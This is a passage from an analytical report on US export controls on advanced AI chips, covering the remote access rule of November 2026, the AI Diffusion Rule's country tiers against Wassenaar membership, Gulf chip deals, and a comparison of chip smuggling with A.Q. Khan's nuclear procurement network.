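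The rule was in force for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains that the United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China also promised general licences for exports of gallium, germanium and other materials.

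When the year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China announced on 9 November that it would keep its own export controls on 16 US organisations suspended for another two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to the latest round of trade talks between the two countries. The matching dates make it very likely that the American extension was part of the same deal.

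The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because another rule already covers most of these subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) dates that rule to 17 November 2023. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Supplying a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore requires a licence even if neither company is on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule would make more difference for chips below the thresholds, such as the H20, and for ordinary goods.

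In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had restated the headquarters requirement. Many exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied, and BIS did not issue guidance confirming that it did until 31 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, the requirement also covers the less powerful chips in 3A090.b, which the guidance did not mention. BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could, until further notice, keep using chips they already had, but as Holland & Knight (2026) observe, it did not define the term.

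The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which restricts exports to users on its Entity List, can also approve users in advance. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, issued in October 2024, lets trusted data centres in certain countries receive chips without an individual licence for each shipment.

### Supercomputers, weapons and military intelligence

The October 2022 rules extended catch-all controls to a new end use, supercomputers. This control is now in section 744.23 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), the part of the EAR on end uses and end users, which covers military and military-intelligence uses in separate sections. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item will help to build or run a supercomputer in China or certain other countries, even if no one intends to use the machine for weapons.

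Under the definition, a supercomputer has at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) The H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, so roughly 4,500 of them would reach the 32-bit threshold. Large AI data centres use far more chips than that. This helps to explain why officials could cite supercomputers in their letter about a chip that was too weak for the control list.

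On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance on training AI models. Under it, a supplier may need a licence to send chips to a cloud company in any country if the supplier knows that the company will use them to train a model for a customer headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applies if the cloud company changes to such a use after receiving the chips. Americans may also need a licence to assist with the training, even if they supply no chips.

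This was a conventional catch-all applied to a new kind of work. It was also very hard to trigger, because a cloud company can usually see how many chips a tenant is using and how much power they draw, but may know nothing about the data or the model's purpose. Even the tenant may not know who will use the finished model. Companion guidance listed warning signs, such as a data centre operator who cannot show that the site has enough power and cooling for the chips ordered. These signs help detect resale, but a genuine data centre with a secretive tenant would show none of them.

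### From buying chips to renting them

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips instead of smuggling them. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a *Financial Times* report that iFlytek, which could not buy the A100, was able to rent access to it through other companies. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, trained models on about 300 rented servers there, and took the results home.

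US law allowed most of this. According to a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and repeated the advice in 2014. BIS reasoned that a customer who only sends in data and receives answers has not received any controlled item.

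The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024 as part of a larger package, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House approved a revised version on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that BIS needs this power because existing law does not clearly cover rented computing, and that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

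The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had meanwhile begun to use licence conditions to find out who was using chips remotely. Under the January 2026 policy that allows some sales to China, BIS requires applicants to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the final recipients must also screen their own customers. These conditions could not apply to chips that needed no licence, which included most of those going to data centres in friendly countries.

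### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on remote access without waiting for Congress. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and added section 744.24 to the EAR. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement applies even if no one suspects a weapons use. It also covers indirect access, so putting a reseller between the data centre and the Chinese customer doesn't avoid it.

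Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of processing performance that BIS uses in its chip entry. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them would exceed the threshold. The table shows how few newer chips would exceed it, assuming eight chips to a server.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
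| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 (2024) | About 36,000 | About 334 | 42 |

The section applies only to chips in entry 3A090 and computers in entry 4A090, so it does not cover the H20, no matter how many a data centre has.

Suppose a US company sells 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway, knowing that the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company has agreed to rent all of them. The chips' combined TPP is 15.8 million and the tenant's ultimate parent is in China, so the seller needs a licence. If the tenant rented only 700 chips, the total would be 11.1 million and the seller would not need one. If the tenant also rented 700 chips at a second site, the seller would need a licence only if the two sites were "linked data centres" (facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole), which would bring the total to 22.2 million.

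Now suppose the Norwegian data centre had no Chinese tenant when it bought the chips, but found one a year later. US export rules define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user, so a chip can be transferred without being moved. The data centre's owner or operator would need a licence before giving the tenant access above the threshold, even if it had not been a party to the original sale. It also could not rely on the usual *de minimis* allowance, which exempts some foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts.

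The rule deals with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing by controlling the movement of a chip, or a change in its use, on the basis of who will rent it. It does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. Someone could still argue that BIS is regulating a service under a law about goods, and the House has made that argument easier by passing a bill to grant BIS this power. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's assertions about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal "contestable".

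Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". An application alone is not enough, so meeting the deadline depends heavily on how quickly officials work. BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so it could approve much of the existing business.

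The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is sensible in principle, but applying it again requires establishing what a chip is doing. ByteDance, for example, runs huge recommendation systems and also develops large language models. Both can run on the same chips, and a company renting out those chips would have trouble telling which one a customer was running.

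The headquarters test is easier to apply, but companies can move their headquarters or change their ownership. It can be hard to say whether a company is still Chinese, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm. BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries. A large cloud company can afford to do this, but a small one may have to accept whatever its customer's lawyers provide. The rule applies a similar test to chip designers. Depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based, some can no longer use certain methods to show a foundry that a chip falls below the thresholds.

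The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to administer, according to the bureau's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Its drafters may revise it, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

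### What Malaysia and Singapore did under their own laws

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting advanced AI chips of US origin needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The chips were not on Malaysia's control list, so the ministry relied on section 12 of the act, a catch-all provision that covers unlisted items. Companies have to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the item or use it for a restricted activity. The ministry described the measure as a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

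The announcement gave Malaysian customs officers a local law to enforce, which the American rules alone could not do. But it was an awkward use of the act, whose restricted activities concern weapons of mass destruction. Control lists normally define goods by their technical properties, but Malaysia defined the chips by their American origin, so an equally powerful Chinese chip needs no permit. The permit requirement applies to chips that leave or pass through the country. A Chinese company that rents servers in a Malaysian data centre doesn't move any chips, so the requirement would not have affected the engineers with the hard drives.

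In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that officials said might contain Nvidia chips. According to the charges, two of them conspired in 2024 to deceive server suppliers by promising that the equipment would go only to the authorised recipient. The third allegedly misled a supplier in 2023 about who the end user would be. The servers, which the government valued at about $390 million, went on to Malaysia. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

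Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act did not clearly cover the servers. Its control list follows the regimes' lists, so at most the servers might have qualified under Wassenaar's 64-bit measure, and prosecutors did not bring that charge. The act's catch-all is limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. To use it, prosecutors would have had to connect the servers to such a weapon or missile, whereas for fraud they needed only a false statement to a supplier.

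Singapore's government has said that it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies there to take them into account. The fraud charges let it act without giving up that position. US suppliers ask for end-user statements because of US rules, and a buyer who signs a false one may commit a crime under Singapore law. But these charges require a deceived victim, and a prosecutor would not have one if the supplier never asked where the servers were going, or knew and didn't care.

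The US government now wants more than this from both governments. A new licence requirement applies to both countries, though not to US-headquartered companies. Under the US rule issued in November, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

### Can suspicion rest on the user alone?

An end cap machined to fit a centrifuge rotor has almost no innocent use, so an order for one is itself evidence of enrichment. An order for steel tubing or vacuum pumps is weaker evidence, and nuclear catch-all controls have always depended on knowing the buyer as well. But officials could usually look for a small number of secret programmes and the front companies that bought for them. An order for 1,000 AI chips shows that someone wants a lot of computing power, but not what they will use it for.

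Checking who the end user is helps less in China than it would elsewhere. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* argues that export controls cannot effectively single out the Chinese military, because the policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the military access to the best commercial AI. If so, a licence officer gains little by establishing that a tenant is a civilian company. But the same argument casts suspicion on every Chinese technology company, including those that have never worked with the military. US policy has moved in that direction, from restricting military users in the 2022 letter to restricting companies by the location of their headquarters in section 744.24. A headquarters test requires no suspicion of the individual company. It works much like an embargo on a country, except that it also covers the country's companies abroad.

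Defenders of user-based controls can reply that large clusters have few possible users. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost billions of dollars, and only a few dozen organisations could use its full capacity. Its operator negotiates with them individually, knows who they are, and has far fewer customers to check than a seller of steel tubes does.

This is a good reply for clusters of that size, but the threshold in section 744.24 is far lower. The 758 H100s needed to exceed it would cost something like $20–30 million and draw about a megawatt. Many universities, banks and drug companies could use that many. The threshold is low because even a cluster this small is useful for training. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024 on H800s, which have the same processing performance as H100s. A customer with 757 of them, just under the limit, could have repeated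 the run in about five months. Training a current leading model takes far more computing power.

The reply is also weaker for running finished models than for training them. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so developers want them in one place or in closely connected ones, where an operator is likely to notice a very large tenant. But a Chinese company that only needed to answer users' questions could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. None of the ten would exceed the threshold or necessarily know about the others.

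## How did the AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers compare with regime membership?

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Instead of relying on officials to vet every buyer of computing power, the rule sorted buyers worldwide into three groups by country. These groups matched regime membership poorly. Of the 41 states that belong to Wassenaar alongside the United States, the rule gave 17 nearly free access to AI chips, set limits for 23, and kept Russia under embargo. Exporters never had to comply, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

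### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send chips in entry 3A090.a anywhere, then created exceptions that depended on the destination. Companies in 18 partner countries could receive the chips without a licence once they promised not to pass them on to forbidden users. The exception also depended on where a company was headquartered, so it would not have covered a Polish company's office in Berlin. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia.

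Every other country fell into a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 of them. A buyer in one of these countries could order a small quantity of chips each year without a licence. For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the country reached a cap, and refuse applications after that. A government that gave the United States security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent.

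BIS set all these limits in total processing performance (TPP). Dividing them by an H100's score of 15,832 gives the number of chips.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| Country cap with full assurances | 1.58 billion | About 100,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | About 40,000 |
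| The same operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | About 320,000 |

A country could host more chips than its cap allowed. The cap counted only licensed chips, which left out small orders, and BIS also excluded chips belonging to approved data-centre operators. By 2027 a country with three approved national operators could have held about a million H100s. The cap was crude for countries without such operators, since it gave India, with 1.4 billion people, the same allowance as Malta, with about half a million.

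### Approved operators and model weights

An operator could get approval in two ways. A company headquartered in the United States or a partner country could apply for universal status and then build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group. Such a company could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from the middle group could apply for national status, one country at a time, within the allocations in the table. BIS set those allocations to lag about 12 months behind the cluster sizes it expected the most advanced models to need.

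To be approved, operators could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, and their server areas could have no windows, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation. A national operator also had to explain how it could show that its chips had not left the country, for example by timing their responses to nearby secure servers. The guidelines also required an arrangement between the host government and the United States for national status. Approval therefore depended on continuing checks of a particular company, which no regime attempts.

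The rule also introduced a control on model weights (the numbers that an AI model learns in training), which no regime has listed. It covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with a presumption of denial for users headquartered outside the favoured countries. BIS reasoned that a thief could copy weights instantly and send them anywhere. It exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, because an adversary would gain nothing by stealing it.

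The chip caps matched this threshold only loosely. If a country had put its whole cap of 50,000 H100s into one cluster and run them at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, they would have performed 10^26 operations in about two months. A training run of that size was close to the frontier in early 2025.

### The favoured list against Wassenaar's members

The Wassenaar Arrangement names its participating states in its December 2025 statement. Besides the United States, they fall into the rule's groups as follows.

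| Group | Wassenaar members | Outside Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom **(17)** | Taiwan |
| Middle group | Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Mexico, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine **(23)** | Brazil, Israel, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the UAE and many others |
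| Arms-embargoed | Russia **(1)** | China, Iran, North Korea and others |

(The list in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) leaves out Australia, but the regulation includes it.)

Seventeen of the favoured countries belong to all four regimes, and the only other one, Taiwan, belongs to none. But a dozen countries in the middle group also belong to all four, including Poland, Switzerland, Portugal and Greece, so no test based on membership could have separated them from the favoured 17.

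### Poland, Switzerland, India and the divided EU

BIS gave two criteria for the favoured list. The government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use AI to advance the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not publish its assessments of individual countries, so any explanation of why a particular country was left off is partly guesswork.

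BIS already included Poland, Switzerland and India in Country Group A:5, a broader list of trusted destinations that can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. Weak export controls therefore don't convincingly explain their omission, and the agency evidently wanted a stricter test for AI chips. India's omission is the easiest to understand, because Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than a thousand high-end servers to Russia, some containing AI chips.

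Alliance with the United States doesn't explain the list either. Only 12 of the United States' 31 NATO allies were on it. The list left out Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, but included Ireland, which is neutral. Ireland hosts many data centres owned by American cloud companies, and these may have counted towards the second criterion. Switzerland, which is also neutral but has fewer such data centres, was not on the list.

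The list included ten European Union member states and excluded the other 17. A company could drive a server from Berlin to Warsaw without a customs check, but under the rule it might have needed an American licence. Two European commissioners objected on the day BIS announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Harithas (2025), in a paper for CSIS, expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted.

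At least at first, the rule would have insulted countries such as Poland and Switzerland more than it harmed them. A Polish company could still have rented chips in Germany, as long as it did not rent enough to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has about 10,000 chips comparable to the H100, roughly a fifth of the country cap, and chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap. But a government planning a much larger national cluster would have needed permission from Washington that its neighbours did not need.

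### What each list rewards

Regime membership shows that a government accepted common rules and was politically acceptable to every existing member when it joined. It is a poor guide to how much anyone trusts that government today, as Russia's membership shows. It also leaves out Taiwan, which cannot join for diplomatic reasons.

The tiers were meant to measure something more current, namely whether chips sent to a country would stay there and serve American interests. BIS could revise them on its own, but other governments had no vote, and the criteria were too vague for a country to know what would get it promoted. Poland could not improve its position by joining another regime, because it was already in all four. The rule reserved a paragraph for states that had earned a higher cap through assurances, but that paragraph was still empty in CustomsMobile's July 2025 copy of the regulations,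 *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

Regimes make political exceptions too, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) did for India in 2008. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had last tested nuclear weapons in 1998. But the United States wanted nuclear trade with India, partly to build a partnership that could balance China, and asked the other NSG members to exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards.

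Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted but dropped their objections in September 2008 after India publicly reaffirmed its moratorium on nuclear testing. India also promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and follow the group's guidelines. Pakistan, which like India has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty, got no exemption.

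This was favouritism towards a strategic partner, much like the favoured list, but all 45 members had to agree, so the United States had to obtain commitments that satisfied its critics. The waiver then applied to every supplier, so France and Russia could use it as freely as American companies. India did not gain NSG membership, which requires a separate consensus.

### The computer tiers of the 1990s

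The closest precedent for the Diffusion Rule is the Clinton administration's January 1996 policy, which sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers. Its thresholds were in MTOPS, an older measure of computer speed.

| Tier | Examples | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most of Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No |
| 2 | Poland, South Korea, most of Latin America and Southeast Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
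| 3 | China, India, Russia, most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Near-total embargo |

The administration moved several countries, including Poland and Brazil, to the first tier in 1999, and merged the rest of the second tier into the first in January 2001. That administration and the next also kept raising the threshold for the third tier, until few civilian sales needed a licence. The tier labels remained in a licence exception, but the system had lost most of its effect by the time BIS replaced MTOPS in 2006.

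The 1996 tiers limited the speed of each machine, so a buyer in Poland could order any number of computers below 10,000 MTOPS. The Diffusion Rule limited the total a country could import, which addressed the problem of buyers combining many weaker machines. But officials would have had to keep a running count of chips across exporters and years, whereas in 1996 they could check a machine's data sheet against the speed limit.

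The older system faded because fast computers became too common to control. The Diffusion Rule ended for political reasons, while American companies still designed most AI chips and a licence requirement could still be effective.

### The objections, and the end of enforcement

Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft attacked the rule. Microsoft argued that customers in the middle group would doubt whether they could keep buying American chips and would turn to China. Harithas thought that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could not replace Nvidia in the short term, because it was one or two generations behind and could not make enough chips. He worried more that the capped countries would adapt to the rule in the longer term.

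BIS had a reasonable case for requiring licences worldwide. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required, and a rule covering only a few suspicious countries would encourage them to buy through others. BIS also expected most small orders to go ahead with little difficulty. This supports scrutiny of large orders everywhere, but it doesn't justify giving Portugal a numerical cap and Spain none. BIS could have given the whole EU favoured status and kept the reporting requirements, with little apparent loss of security.

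The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to start complying. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the agency told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The repeal and the replacement both took another eighteen months.

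### Deals with the Gulf states

In the meantime, the administration negotiated with some countries individually. Saudi Arabia and the UAE already needed licences under the October 2023 rules, which gave Washington leverage. When President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. Even if all of these were H100s, a year's imports would be ten times the Diffusion Rule's country cap.

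The first large approvals for local companies were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At about 36,000 TPP a chip, the score of the slightly older B200, each company's full purchase would come to at least 1.26 billion TPP. That exceeds the old rule's cap for a whole country, but the rule might still have allowed purchases on roughly this scale, because an approved national operator could have had 1.58 billion TPP by then.

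The bigger change was in how a country qualified. The Diffusion Rule published its caps and operator standards, so any company in the middle group could at least see the requirements. The two Gulf governments, neither of which belongs to any export control regime, negotiated their terms privately, in talks that also covered investment in the United States. A bilateral deal can include tighter security conditions than a general rule, but other governments cannot easily tell which concession secured the chips, or expect the same terms if they match it.

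### The repeal and the five new countries

The November 2026 rule that restricted remote access to chips also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that it removed the control on model weights and the licence exceptions that supported the country caps, but kept two provisions. These are an exception that lets private companies receive chips to make or store servers, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

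BIS restored the country-based licence requirements from before January 2025, which cover China, Russia, the Gulf states and others, but not Poland, Switzerland or India. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged these five to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

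The new list is based only on suspected diversion, a simpler principle than the tiers used. Thailand and Brazil are on it despite being major non-NATO allies, and Singapore is on it despite belonging to Pax Silica, the State Department's group on AI supply chains. None of the five listed countries belongs to Wassenaar, but neither do most of the countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left off, so membership doesn't explain the choice. BIS did not mention the five countries in its press release on the rule.

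American companies are largely exempt from this requirement. If the final recipient or user of the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the exporter needs no licence for the five countries and only has to report the transaction. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each ordered the same 5,000 chips for a new data centre in Johor, only the Malaysian company's supplier would have to apply for a licence. Both data centres would still come under the separate control on renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

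BIS has some reason to trust American owners more, because it can fine them, prosecute their executives and cut off their supply, none of which is easy with a small company in Johor. The exemption also suits an administration that wants foreign countries to run their AI on American-owned infrastructure. But American ownership establishes only who is responsible for the chips, and doesn't prevent an employee from diverting them or a tenant from hiding its identity.

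The exemption also treats allied companies worse than the Diffusion Rule would have. Under the 2025 rule, a British or Japanese cloud company could have applied for universal status on nearly the same terms as an American one, then built in Singapore without a licence for each shipment. Under the 2026 rule, Britain and Japan face no new country requirement, but their companies need licences in Singapore that their American competitors do not.

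## How does AI chip smuggling compare with nuclear procurement networks?

AI chip smugglers and nuclear procurement networks work in much the same way. Brokers buy restricted goods for a hidden customer, lie to the seller about who will use them, and ship them through a country with weak checks. Both kinds of network have operated in Malaysia. But a nuclear buyer had to assemble a complete set of specialised parts for a secret plant, while a Chinese AI developer can use almost any advanced chip from any source. Governments broke up the biggest nuclear network after seizing five containers of parts, but they would have to intercept chips on a far larger scale to affect China's supply.

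### How Khan's network supplied Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, started as a buyer. He worked in the Dutch enrichment industry in the early 1970s. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), he once had unsupervised access to advanced centrifuge designs there for 16 days. In August 1975 Pakistan began buying parts from European companies that supplied the Dutch enrichment industry.

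*AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, recounts how Khan later used this buying network to sell. His first major customer was Iran, which received centrifuge assistance in 1987, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*. In 1990 he made an offer to Iraq, whose officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample first. North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000.

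Libya placed a much larger order of 10,000 centrifuges, enough to produce material for roughly ten nuclear weapons a year. Each machine has about a hundred different components, so the network had to buy or make around a million parts. It used half a dozen main workshops, chosen for what each could make. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies. A South African company built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the machines, and tried but failed to make the steel rotors. Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff, made stationary aluminium parts, which were about 15 per cent of all the components.

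Most of the goods went through Dubai, where customs officers in the free zone asked few questions. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based there, arranged much of the trade. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) reports that he described the network as a loose group of middlemen with no rigid hierarchy. Some had known Khan since his years in the Netherlands.

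Many suppliers did not know what they were making. SCOPE's staff thought their parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the 300 tonnes of aluminium they used was not a controlled item. The police had some motive to clear a Malaysian company, but Albright and Hinderstein also thought SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of what the parts were for. Malaysian nuclear experts who later looked at photographs of the parts could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge.

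NSG membership did not prevent any of this. Albright and Hinderstein point out that because South Africa and Turkey were members, companies there could buy from other member states with almost no checks on the end use. Malaysia was not a member and had weak export controls.

### The cargo of the BBC China

The CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory by August 2003, according to *New York Times* reporters Sanger and Bonner. US intelligence followed five containers of parts to Dubai, where they were loaded onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Tripoli. On 4 October the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, where American and Italian officials removed the containers.

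The Malaysian police list nine kinds of component from the containers, totalling 25,442 pieces, or about 2.5 per cent of what Libya needed. Three of the nine entries, including the casings, have 2,208 pieces each, so the cargo probably held parts for about 2,200 machines, just over a fifth of the order.

The officials missed some Turkish-made centrifuge parts on the same ship, and these reached Libya. Tahir also told the police that he had sent a further consignment of electrical equipment two weeks later without trouble.

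The seizure was important mainly as evidence. Western agencies had been watching Khan for years but could not reveal what they knew without exposing their sources inside the network. RUSI explains that the seized parts allowed the United States and Britain to confront Libya, which was already negotiating with them. Libya publicly gave up its weapons programmes in December. The investigation also spread to other suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* traces the discovery of the gas-handling system, in a police raid in Johannesburg, back to the ship. Khan confessed on television in early 2004. Pakistan pardoned him, put him under house arrest and did not let foreign investigators question him in person.

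It is less clear how close Libya had come to a bomb. Much of its equipment had barely been unpacked, and few people in the country could have assembled it. Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have finished the plant in four or five years with the network's help. That estimate seems optimistic, because the network had not managed to make the rotors.

### The tools against such networks

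President George W. Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) four months before the seizure. Participating states promise to help one another stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* notes that the initiative has no secretariat and creates no new legal framework, so each government has to act under its existing laws. The initiative began with 11 states, and 116 now endorse it, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint statement exercise Pacific Shield 2025* (2025). Participants practise boarding ships and searching ports together, and Singapore has hosted two of the exercises.

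Some interdiction work takes place before a ship sails. In February 2005, according to the Arms Control Association's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, US officials warned a European government that a company there was preparing to send coolers to Iran that were suitable for its heavy-water reactor programme.

Bush administration officials repeatedly credited the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) with the interception of the ship BBC China. However, *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese, 2005) reports that John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the interception, called the operation "separate" and said it came out of earlier efforts to track Khan. Wolf's account is more credible than the officials' speeches because he had been responsible for nonproliferation and had retired by the time he gave it. The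 PSI may still have sped up later operations, because officials in different countries already knew whom to call.

The UN Security Council also appointed panels of experts to investigate how Iran and North Korea evaded sanctions. The experts examined seized goods and published the names of companies involved, which any country's licensing officers could use. Neither panel still operates. Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in March 2024, and eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. Wassenaar's members similarly responded to Russian vetoes by acting outside the group.

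The Iran panel ended with the 2015 nuclear deal. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany restored the old UN sanctions through a procedure that no one could veto (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The three countries maintain that this also revived the panel and the committee above it, but China and Russia reject the restoration of sanctions itself as invalid (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). In September 2026, the committee still had no chair and the panel had no experts (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

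The 2015 deal had also created a procurement channel through which Iran could legally buy items on the NSG's dual-use list. The exporter's government sent a proposal to a working group of the countries in the deal, and the Security Council made the final decision. The channel made cheating easier to prove, because buying a listed item any other way broke the rules, whatever Iran wanted it for.

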